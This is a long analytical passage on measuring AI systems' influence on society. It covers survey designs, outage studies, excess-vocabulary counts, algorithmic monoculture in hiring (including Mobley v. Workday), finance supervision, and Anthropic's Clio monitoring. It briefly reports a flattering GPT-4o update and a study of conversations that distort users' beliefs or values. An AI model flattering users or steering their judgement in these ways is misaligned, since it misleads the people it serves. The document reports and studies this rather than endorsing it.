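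Researchers who cannot forbid people to use a service can encourage some of them to use it, for example by offering free subscriptions to people chosen at random. They then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they took it up. This keeps the groups comparable, but many people will ignore the offer or would have used the service anyway. If the offer raises use by 20 percentage points, a one-point effect on the people it persuades produces a difference of 0.2 points between the groups. The study must then be 25 times larger, with about 980,000 people per group. Where 95% of people already use the service, an offer can raise use by five points at most, and the study needs nearly 16 million people per group.

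Asking users to stop is more promising in such a population. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a diary study of knowledge workers who went without large language models for four days. It notes that most research observes people while the tool is available, which reveals little about how much they depend on it. Four days may be enough to show that a work routine depends on the tool, but an opinion formed over two years of use would hardly have time to fade.

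### When non-users read what users write

Comparing users with non-users can miss part of a service's effect, even when the control group is otherwise perfect, because non-users also read text that users wrote with AI. Suppose using the service shifts opinion by one point, and reading other people's AI-assisted text shifts everyone by another half point. Users move by 1.5 points and non-users by 0.5, so the comparison shows a one-point effect and misses the half-point shift across the whole population.

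Alternatively, users may already have absorbed the lean, so reading such text changes only non-users. If non-users move by half a point, the difference between the groups shrinks to half a point. The study then needs 157,000 people per group and will still measure only half the true effect.

Researchers can reduce spillover by assigning whole towns or schools, instead of individuals, to use a system or do without it. But people in the same town tend to be similar, so each additional respondent adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of respondents per town and ρ measures their similarity. With 1,000 respondents per town and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, and each side of the comparison needs about 431 towns. Some spillover remains because online posts cross town boundaries. In the Twitter simulation by Tsirtsis and colleagues,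 the largest shifts came mostly from people passing altered opinions on to one another, so a comparison of individuals could miss more of the effect than it finds.

### Holdouts and staggered releases

Unlike outside researchers, a company can withhold a feature from a randomly chosen group of its own users, called a holdout, and compare them with the rest. A service with 159.1 million users has more than enough people for this. If 2% of those invited answer a survey, the company must invite about 1.96 million people in each group, or 1.2% of its users, to get 39,200 answers per group.

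The comparison works only if held-out users go without the assistant's influence. Models from competing companies lean in similar directions, so users who switch to a rival may still be exposed to the same lean. If 40% of them do, the difference falls to 0.6 points, and the company needs about 109,000 answers per group and 5.4 million invitations. Users who resent losing a feature may also be less willing to answer the survey, so the two groups of respondents would differ for a reason unrelated to opinion. Giving held-out users a version without the lean would avoid much of this, since few would notice the change.

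A holdout must also begin before the company gives the feature to everyone and last long enough for influence to build up. Both requirements are inconvenient for the company's business. The company decides what to measure and whether to publish, so a regulator who wanted to rely on the result would need to agree on the plan with the company in advance.

Companies often release a product in some countries before others, which offers another comparison. Researchers measure how opinion changes in the first country after the release and subtract the change in a country that does not have the product yet. This assumes that opinion in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel. An election in one country could easily break that assumption, and companies may launch first where people are already enthusiastic about AI.

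*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers who lost access to a language model, gives two further reasons for caution when estimating effects from gradual adoption. People who adopt a tool early may differ in skill or motivation, and they also experience its effects for longer. The longer exposure can hide a real effect. Suppose a service shifts opinion by half a point in each of its first two years, and country A receives it in year one and country B in year two. Both countries move by half a point during year two, so a researcher who uses A as the control group for B finds no effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing B only with places that do not yet have the service, but after a worldwide release no such places remain.

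### Outages as natural experiments

*Beyond Code* argues that a sudden loss of access allows a more precise estimate of an AI system's influence, because it affects everyone at once and nobody chose it. Service outages are natural experiments of this kind. Stock markets are a good place to study their effects because exchanges record the time of every trade.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. They studied eight outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, and the drop was roughly 10% of average volume (Chong, *Generative AI and the stock market*). The drop began only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to understand information rather than to place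 orders. It was also sharper for companies that had just published news.

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 outages during 2023 and 2024 for evidence that ChatGPT makes investors think alike. For 2,340 stocks, the study compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Trading volume among retail investors (private individuals) fell by 5.6%, which shows that investors use ChatGPT, but not that it makes them think alike. Stocks also moved together less during outages, as one would expect if ChatGPT normally gives many investors similar answers. A single common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in price movements across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times.

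The same study reports that investors disagreed more about individual stocks during outages. It infers this disagreement from unusually high turnover, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that total volume fell. The two studies cover different outages and stocks, but their results are still hard to reconcile. The first study's figures for price movements are more persuasive but also indirect, because Xiaoxue He had no access to investors' questions, ChatGPT's answers or individual trading accounts.

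WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that the direction of retail trades began to follow what the researchers call AI sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that this alignment fell away during outages. A researcher quoted by CUHK Business School suggests a more modest interpretation, that generative AI repeats the market's existing mood and has no independent influence on trading. Repetition alone wouldn't explain why the alignment weakened during outages, but it could if investors trusted the repeated mood enough to act on it, which the same researcher considers possible.

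All these studies assume that nothing else changed when the service failed. That assumption would be wrong if a major news event drew so many people to ChatGPT that it crashed. Cheng and colleagues checked that other services had not failed at the same time, and Xiaoxue He found that the fall in retail trading remained after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements. Investors may also have switched to another chatbot, in which case the studies understate the effect of AI as a whole.

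The method has a more serious limitation for studying accumulated influence, because an outage removes access to the AI but people keep what they have already learned from it. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared it with automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its normal level, while programs already running kept trading as usual. Wu also cites research finding that customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

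Opinions may persist in the same way. In the earlier model of repeated use, the accumulated shift settles at e/(1 − r), where e is the effect of one use and r is the fraction that survives until the next. If an outage then makes someone miss one use, the shift falls by only e. That is a tenth of the accumulated shift if r is 0.9 and a hundredth if r is 0.99, so the longer influence lasts, the less of it an outage can reveal.

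Using a short outage to measure an effect also requires an outcome that is recorded continuously, and political opinion is not. Longer interruptions are rare. *Beyond Code* discusses a study of programmers during Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT. The study found no significant overall change in their output, but it covered only a short period.

### Following the same people for years

Long-running panels question the same people repeatedly, so they can track a slow change that a study of an outage would miss. Researchers compare how much each person's answers change, which removes any fixed difference between users and non-users. If answers a year apart have a correlation of 0.8, comparing changes also cuts the number of people needed to detect a one-point effect from 39,200 to about 15,700 per group. If the correlation is only 0.5, the number needed stays the same.

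The main assumption is that, without AI, users' opinions would have changed in the same way as non-users' did. This is doubtful for people whose lives are changing. Someone who loses a job may start using a chatbot heavily and become more pessimistic about politics, even though the chatbot did not cause the pessimism. People also leave panels. If 15% drop out every year, about 44% remain after five years, so researchers would need to start with about 35,000 people per group to end with 15,700.

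A panel also needs a baseline. A panel that started before ChatGPT's release can show what its members thought before they had access to such systems. A regulator who starts a panel now can follow later changes, but cannot recover that baseline for people who have used AI for years.

### Traces in text

Published writing provides a ready-made baseline because there is a huge amount of it, it is dated, and it goes back to before chatbots. Researchers can compare current word use with the earlier trend without help from AI companies and without finding people who do not use AI.

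In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method for counting excess deaths in an epidemic. For each word in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate how many abstracts would contain it in 2024, then compared this estimate with the actual number. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

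Any single word is absent from most AI-assisted texts, so the researchers combined many words. One group of 291 rare words gave an excess of 13.6%, and a separate group of ten common words gave 13.4%. The researchers concluded that AI systems had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The true share was probably higher, because a system can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

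A little algebra shows how large the undercount can be. Let β be the share of papers that an AI system helped to write. Let h be the share of purely human papers that contain at least one of the marker words, and a the share of AI-assisted papers that do. The share of all papers with a marker word is then

q = (1 − β)h + βa

It follows that β = (q − h)/(a − h). Nobody can observe a, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). The older method used q − h as the minimum, which is lower. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 and was expected in 33%. The older method gives a minimum of 17%, and the new formula gives 25%.

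This example comes from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They chose larger groups of words so that almost every AI-assisted paper would contain at least one. This brings *a* close to 1 and the minimum close to the true value. On simulated data with a known answer, the procedure's error was below two percentage points. They applied it to almost 1.2 million open-access papers and found that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025. Their estimate for abstracts in 2024 is 31%, more than twice the earlier minimum, though the two collections of papers also differ.

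The 89% figure includes papers in which an AI system edited just one passage. In extracts of equal length, the researchers found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. AI assistance is therefore most common where authors interpret their results, which is also where a lean could matter most.

The estimates depend on how human writing would have changed without AI, which becomes harder to guess each year. Holzwarth and colleagues report that about 83% of full papers in 2022 contained a word from one of their lists, rising to 95% in 2025. If 83% would still have contained one without AI, the formula implies that 71% of papers had AI help in 2025. If changes in human writing alone would have raised the share to 90%, the formula gives 50%. People may pick up the vocabulary from AI-assisted texts, or avoid it because it now raises suspicion.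 The researchers believe these changes are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing with AI, and point to a survey in which over 70% of respondents reported using language models for help with writing in mid-2025.

### From use to speech and opinion

A regulator could use such counts to see how widely AI systems are used in written work and how quickly that use is growing, but the counts do not show that anyone has changed their mind. The method works because words like "delves" have almost nothing to do with a paper's subject, so few other events could explain their sudden rise. For the same reason, they are not evidence of the author's views. A rise in words that do express opinions could have other causes. During the pandemic, nearly all the excess words that Kobak and colleagues found were about the disease, and no method based on word counts alone could separate an AI system's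 influence on such words from the influence of events.

Speech comes closer to showing a change in people themselves, because AI assistants don't edit spontaneous conversation. Both studies of biomedical writing cite work by Yakura and others as early evidence that people have begun to use AI-associated words when they speak. A study of speech would have to exclude talks read from a script, since an AI system may have written the script. Even in spontaneous speech, someone who has learned to say "delve" hasn't necessarily changed their opinions.

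Language may also become more uniform. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 79% of papers from elsewhere contained one of the words that Holzwarth and colleagues tracked. By 2025 the shares were 96% and 95%, which the researchers call strong convergence. Some of it is unavoidable because neither share can exceed 100%, and some may be welcome because AI helps people publish in a language that is not their own. Holzwarth and colleagues cite *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati and others, 2026) for the concern that dependence on the same models could also make reasoning more uniform and remove a source of new ideas. The word counts support the claim about vocabulary but do not measure reasoning.

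Loss of variety, like polarisation, can leave the average opinion unchanged, so researchers also need to compare how widely answers or texts vary.

### What users post about

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then checked whether each topic became more or less common around the dates of major releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to rise shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

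To see whether someone could have noticed the rise at the time, the researchers also replayed the posts day by day through a statistical test designed to limit false alarms. It raised an alert about therapy as early as 29 October 2024, about six months before GPT-4o's flattering update drew wide public attention. But the researchers already knew which topic would matter. The alert also depended on how the software had sorted the posts. When they used the categories it had learned from the forum's first months, the test raised no alert.

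The number of posts about a topic is a poor measure of how many people are affected. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people post about what they find new or upsetting. Posts about programming became less frequent over the three years, probably because using ChatGPT for it had become routine or the discussion had moved to specialised forums. Rare but intense experiences can be overrepresented. In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30.5% of complaints about the change involved emotional attachment or support, although another study had classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as related to companionship or social and emotional issues.

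Dai and colleagues do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the increase, and OpenAI introduced other features, including memory and a new voice mode, at around the same time. Still, their method is cheap, and regulators can use it to find problems that nobody had thought to measure. It is much less suited to detecting slow changes of opinion, because people may not notice these changes and so cannot post about them.

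### Simulated groups

Some researchers avoid the difficulties of studying people by simulating them. For *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) ran 50,000 group discussions in which language models played the participants. Each simulated participant rated a controversial statement on a five-point scale, exchanged views with others over several rounds and, in most versions, consulted an AI assistant. Grisold and Schneider then compared the final average ratings from discussions with and without an assistant.

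In groups with varied members, an assistant instructed to be neutral changed the average rating by 0.069 points. In groups of similar people, it changed the average by 0.123 points, perhaps because it interrupted members who were reinforcing one another's views. An assistant that knew a person's profile and argued against their position changed the average by 0.211 points in the varied groups. Knowing the profile made little difference when the assistant was neutral.

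These numbers give the size of each change but not its direction. Some change would appear even if the assistant had no influence, because two runs of the same discussion rarely end with identical ratings. The comparisons between types of assistant are therefore more informative than the individual figures. Grisold and Schneider also caution that their results are not direct evidence about people, since language models can exaggerate some human tendencies and understate the differences between individuals.

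They nevertheless suggest that regulators might require companies to instruct their models to be neutral, though they acknowledge that this could reduce the diversity of views. A simulation is too weak a basis for such a rule, but it can help researchers decide whom to study. If assistants have more influence on people whose friends all agree, a panel that recruits more of those people would have a better chance of detecting that influence than one that spreads the same number of interviews evenly across the population.

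## Finding common dependence among institutions

Surveys of individuals cannot show whether many institutions have come to depend on the same AI system. Such dependence, called algorithmic monoculture, can arise by accident if, for example, ten employers each buy the same screening tool without knowing what the others have bought. The supplier's default settings, such as the score below which the tool recommends rejection, then become a common policy that the employers never agreed on. As staff come to trust the tool, they may check less of its work and correct fewer of its errors.

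### Ten employers and one model

Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all follow the same model, all ten reject the same one in five good applicants. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so an auditor who examines the employers one by one cannot tell the two cases apart.

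Staff who check the model's advice can restore some of the lost independence. The last two rows of this table cover the case where each employer's staff catch some of the shared model's errors, independently of staff elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Each employer's error rate | Good applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| Shared model, no checking | 20% | 1 in 5 |
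| Shared model, staff catch 10% of errors | 18% | 1 in 14 |
| Shared model, staff catch 50% of errors | 10% | 1 in 5,120 |

Between the last two rows, better checking cuts each employer's error rate by less than half but makes rejection by all ten more than 300 times rarer. The benefit would be smaller if staff everywhere missed the same errors.

A regulator who could compare two employers' decisions about the same people would not need many cases to detect dependence on the same model. Suppose each employer wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. Of 100 good applicants to both, about four would be rejected by both employers if their errors were independent, and about 20 if they followed the same model. By comparison, detecting a one-point shift in public opinion takes tens of thousands of people. The hard part is linking the employers' records and establishing which applicants were good.

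Even then, a high rate of joint rejection doesn't prove that the employers share a model, because some good applicants are hard for anyone to assess. Suppose a quarter of good applicants face a 50% chance of rejection at each employer, perhaps because their careers are unusual, and the rest face a 10% chance. Each employer still wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants on average, but all ten now reject about one in 4,100, even though they share no model.

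### When a better tool leads to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that when firms share a tool, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the tool is more accurate than what each firm used before. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

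The problem arises when the second firm chooses, because if both firms use the algorithm, the second has to take the algorithm's runner-up. Its own recruiters would give it an independent ranking, and their first choice might still be available. In the ranking models for which the result holds, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its runner-up.

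A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Recruiters and the algorithm both rank the candidates, and a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. The recruiters' first choice is worth 2.43 on average, and the algorithm's is worth 2.47. Each firm then does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet two firms that use their own recruiters hire people worth an average of 4.48 in total, while two that share the algorithm hire people worth 4.47.

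The loss is tiny, and it disappears once the algorithm's first choice is worth more than about 2.48. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a loss is possible, but not that it is large or common. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. A sufficiently better shared model will beat a variety of worse ones on average quality. Regulators therefore have more reason to worry about whether a shared model's errors keep falling on the same people than about a drop in average quality.

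### How often different models make the same mistake

Institutions that use AI models from different suppliers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them.

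Brand names can therefore be misleading. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A regulator listing suppliers by name would count them separately, even though they were effectively a single supplier for these questions.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority often chose a different answer. An institution that uses a second model to check the first may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

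Some of this agreement arises because some questions have a plausible wrong answer that many models give. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how often a given pair would make the same mistake anyway. A regulator needs both the raw rate, which shows how often a person would meet the same error at two institutions, and the corrected rate, which helps show whether similarities between the models are responsible.

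*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. A ratio of 1 means no excess overlap. In the ten-employer example, the same shared model gives a ratio of 5 for two employers and about two million for all ten, so regulators should compare ratios only between groups with the same number of institutions.

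The researchers then trained models to predict employment, income and health insurance from US census records. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, even though the two sets of models had almost identical error rates. These failures also overlapped more when measured by individual than by racial group, so an audit that compares only group averages can miss the overlap.

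Systems that share components do not always fail the same people more often. In a test with photographs, the researchers expected models built on a common foundation (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) to have the most failures in common, but models trained from scratch did. Knowing what systems share can help a regulator decide which systems to examine, but it cannot replace comparing their decisions. Regulators also cannot rely on better accuracy to solve the problem. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that improvements to individual models did little to reduce shared failures among systems already in use.

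### Evidence from hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants through online games. From December 2018 to December 2022, its models scored about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Most employers did not share a model, but 12 of the games were the same for every position, and an applicant's results remained in use for 330 days. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications. Employers probably rejected most of these without reading them, since the average position received 2,404 applications.

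Among people who applied to four positions, the models advised against 10% at all four. If the decisions had been independent and each had the average rejection rate, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers then made a more exact comparison using each position's own rejection rate. However many positions people applied to, more were rejected from all of them than independent decisions would have produced. Among those who applied to ten, the models advised against 4% at all ten.

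The researchers also examined an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce, which suggests that the excess comes from having a single supplier. But the economists made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Such differences alone can produce an excess, as in the example of unusual careers. The researchers had no separate measure of the real applicants' quality, so they could not tell how much of the excess was error.

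Shared screening also did not permanently blacklist applicants. When the researchers had 495 models assess 939 past applicants, even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. However, people would have had to apply to about 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Combining the employers' data concealed racial disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines generally call for scrutiny when the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. In 10.6% of individual positions, the gap for Black applicants met both conditions. An auditor therefore needs to compare outcomes across employers to find people whom all of them reject, and to examine each position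 separately to find discrimination that the average hides.

Newer screening tools use language models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten language models from different companies by having each repeatedly choose between two synthetic candidates for a job. The study counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If the models had chosen by independent coin tosses, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The models excluded 5.6% before the further training that turns them into assistants, and 17.3% after it.

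Much of that increase may be legitimate, because the further training also made the models give more weight to qualifications. But it increased their bias against older candidates too, and the finished models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. These percentages do not describe real hiring, because the tests used fairly small models and simplified profiles. The tests do show that employers can buy models from ten different companies and still disadvantage the same group. Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators use standard tests to measure how closely different employers' biases match.

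### The case for a shared system

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics exaggerate the danger of exclusion. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. A person whom the shared algorithm ranks second loses the first job but can get the next one, because the top candidate has already been hired. Varied algorithms exclude people too, since someone whom every employer ranks second may lose each job to a different person. Bias may also be easier to find and remove in one shared system than in many different ones.

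The hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this argument. When firms shared a model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because several firms wanted them and they could choose. Applying widely also mattered less, so people without the time to send dozens of applications were at less of a disadvantage. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, but about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. Firms hired the best applicants when each used the latest model from one of several companies, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did.

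The argument from a fixed number of jobs does not apply to decisions without a quota, such as whether someone qualifies for a disability benefit or whether a scan shows cancer. If a shared model wrongly refuses a valid claim, no other claimant gains. Even in hiring, the number of unemployed people does not show whether the same people remain unemployed year after year. Regulators should therefore worry most about shared models where one institution's mistake does not create an opening for somebody else, or where the same people face the model repeatedly.

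### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether applicants can challenge a shared hiring system as a group. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday systems and was rejected every time, once at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue, partly on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent.

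The court provisionally allowed a group claim for age discrimination in May 2025. People who had applied through Workday at age 40 or older since 24 September 2020 could join until March 2026, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026). More than 15,000 joined. Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that the plaintiffs asked in September 2026 for class status on claims of age, sex, race and disability discrimination. According to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs argue that Workday used the same screening technology across its customers, so a court can decide for everyone at once whether it produces unequal results.

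Workday disputes this. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company opposed the wider classes and asked the judge to dissolve the age group. Workday says that two companies built the three tools at issue, that the tools were trained on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the members of the age group. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said that customers keep full control of hiring and that the tools do not make the decisions.

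The hearing on class status is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), and the court has not ruled whether the tools discriminate. The dispute over class status depends partly on facts an investigator could check. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but that figure does not measure how many switched on the same tool or followed its advice. An investigator could run the same applications through several customers' settings and compare the results.

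Even if the plaintiffs won, there would still be a gap, because discrimination law protects people from unequal treatment linked to characteristics such as race, age or sex. Bommasani and colleagues point out in their study of pymetrics that someone whom a shared model rejects everywhere for a reason unrelated to these characteristics falls outside the categories that agencies can investigate. The US employment regulator collects figures on companies' workforces, but they are anonymous totals and cannot show that ten companies rejected the same person.

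### Finance

Financial supervisors watch shared suppliers more closely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, published a report on monitoring AI in finance. It sets out indicators of how widely firms use AI and how heavily they depend on a few suppliers. The indicators of dependence include how important a service is and how easily a firm could replace it. The Board found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and that comparable data were scarce.

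The EU and the UK can supervise critical suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, which supervisors use to identify critical suppliers. The first EU list, from November 2025, names 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop or sell AI models, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In the UK, the Treasury designates critical suppliers, but by January 2026, a year after the regime took effect, it had not designated any.

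These regimes mainly address the risk that a supplier fails or suffers a cyberattack. A model that works without interruption but gives every bank the same bad advice is a different problem. Counting suppliers is a poor way to find it, because two banks can run different models on the same cloud, or the same model on different clouds. A supervisor could instead send identical loan applications to several banks' systems and compare the decisions. The earlier finding that stocks moved together less during ChatGPT outages is indirect evidence of common influence on trading, but it does not show which institutions were involved.

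### Government

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which made it possible to see where Claude was in use when President Trump ordered agencies to remove it. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, Commerce Department staff used it for analytical reports and data visualisations, and the Idaho National Laboratory was testing it for coding and other tasks. Customs and Border Protection used Anthropic as one of several suppliers to summarise documents and generate text.

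Such entries describe tasks, but an investigator also needs to know which decisions depend on those tasks. If an official reads only a model's summary of a case, what the model left out may affect the decision, even if the inventory records no automated decision. General-purpose assistants are harder still to list by task. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff, who could use it for work that nobody compiling an inventory had anticipated.

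Word counts like those in the biomedical studies can reveal AI use that inventories miss. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or modified nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024. The estimate does not identify which models were used.

### How a regulator could measure common dependence

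The first step is to list which decisions use which underlying model. For each use, the list should include the model's version, the settings the institution chose, and the point at which a person sees the result. American inventories and European registers of financial contracts contain some of this information. No comparable public register covers private employers, and the Workday case shows why the list needs more than the software company's name.

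The regulator can then give several institutions the same test cases and measure how often their decisions agree. Some cases should have a clear right answer, so the regulator can separate shared errors from justified agreement. The cases should also resemble real ones, since models may agree more on simplified profiles than on full applications. Researchers already compare models this way, and the pymetrics study did so with real applicants, but no regulator appears to do it routinely across institutions. The pymetrics study depended on a company that volunteered its data, and it warns that its findings may discourage other companies from doing the same.

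How often staff overrule the system is also hard to interpret. If they overrule 2% of its recommendations, the system may be right 98% of the time, or they may barely be looking. A regulator can tell which is true by adding fictitious cases with known errors. If staff correct 100 out of 200 such errors, they catch about half, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. Comparing results across institutions would also show whether staff everywhere miss the same errors. Employers may keep records of overruled recommendations, but no regulator appears to collect them across institutions or test staff in this way.

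Finally, institutions can have staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's advice. If the institutions agree with each other much less on these cases than on similar ones where they used the system, the system is probably causing the agreement. Both samples include applicants who are hard for anyone to assess, so those applicants should not account for the difference. However, years of reliance on the system may already have weakened the staff's own judgement. Outages sometimes create a rough version of this test, but regulators do not appear to require a planned one. A planned test can use a few cases at a time, without shutting the system down.

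## What companies' own monitoring shows and misses

The companies that run AI assistants have evidence that outside testers and survey researchers cannot collect. They store users' conversations, so they can see what people ask and how the system replies. They can run experiments on live users, such as withholding a change from some of them. They also know when they replaced one version of a model with another, so they can compare conversations from before and after.

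In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real-world use. Outside researchers can read the labs' published analyses, which often answer the labs' own questions, or use public collections of conversations such as WildChat, which overrepresent casual use.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Nobody can read millions of messages a day, and many users would object if company staff tried. Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, in which language models read the conversations and staff see summaries. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works.

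In Clio, a model first reads each conversation and notes features such as the topic, the language and the number of turns, leaving out private information. Software then converts each topic description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups descriptions with similar numbers. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary. There can be thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy that lets an analyst start with "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any summary that still includes private details.

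In 2024, running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To check its results, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

This kind of analysis can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. Using Clio, Anthropic found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke its rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic closed the accounts. For safety investigations, the company switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts, so its staff can see much more than it publishes.

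A slight lean in Claude's answers would be harder to find. Clio normally groups conversations by what users ask for, so a lean could be spread over thousands of groups about schools, taxes and job applications without an analyst noticing it. Analysts can have Clio record which side an answer favours, but they have to suspect a lean first. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio misses rare behaviour, cannot prove that a pattern is absent, and does not show what people do after a conversation. Their published results exclude business customers, so they reveal little about whether employers or banks depend on the same model.

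### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used Clio to look for harm to users' judgement. It defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk of a conversation having one of these effects.

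The study used a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each type of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might increase the risk: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and willingness to treat it as an authority. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the larger model checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

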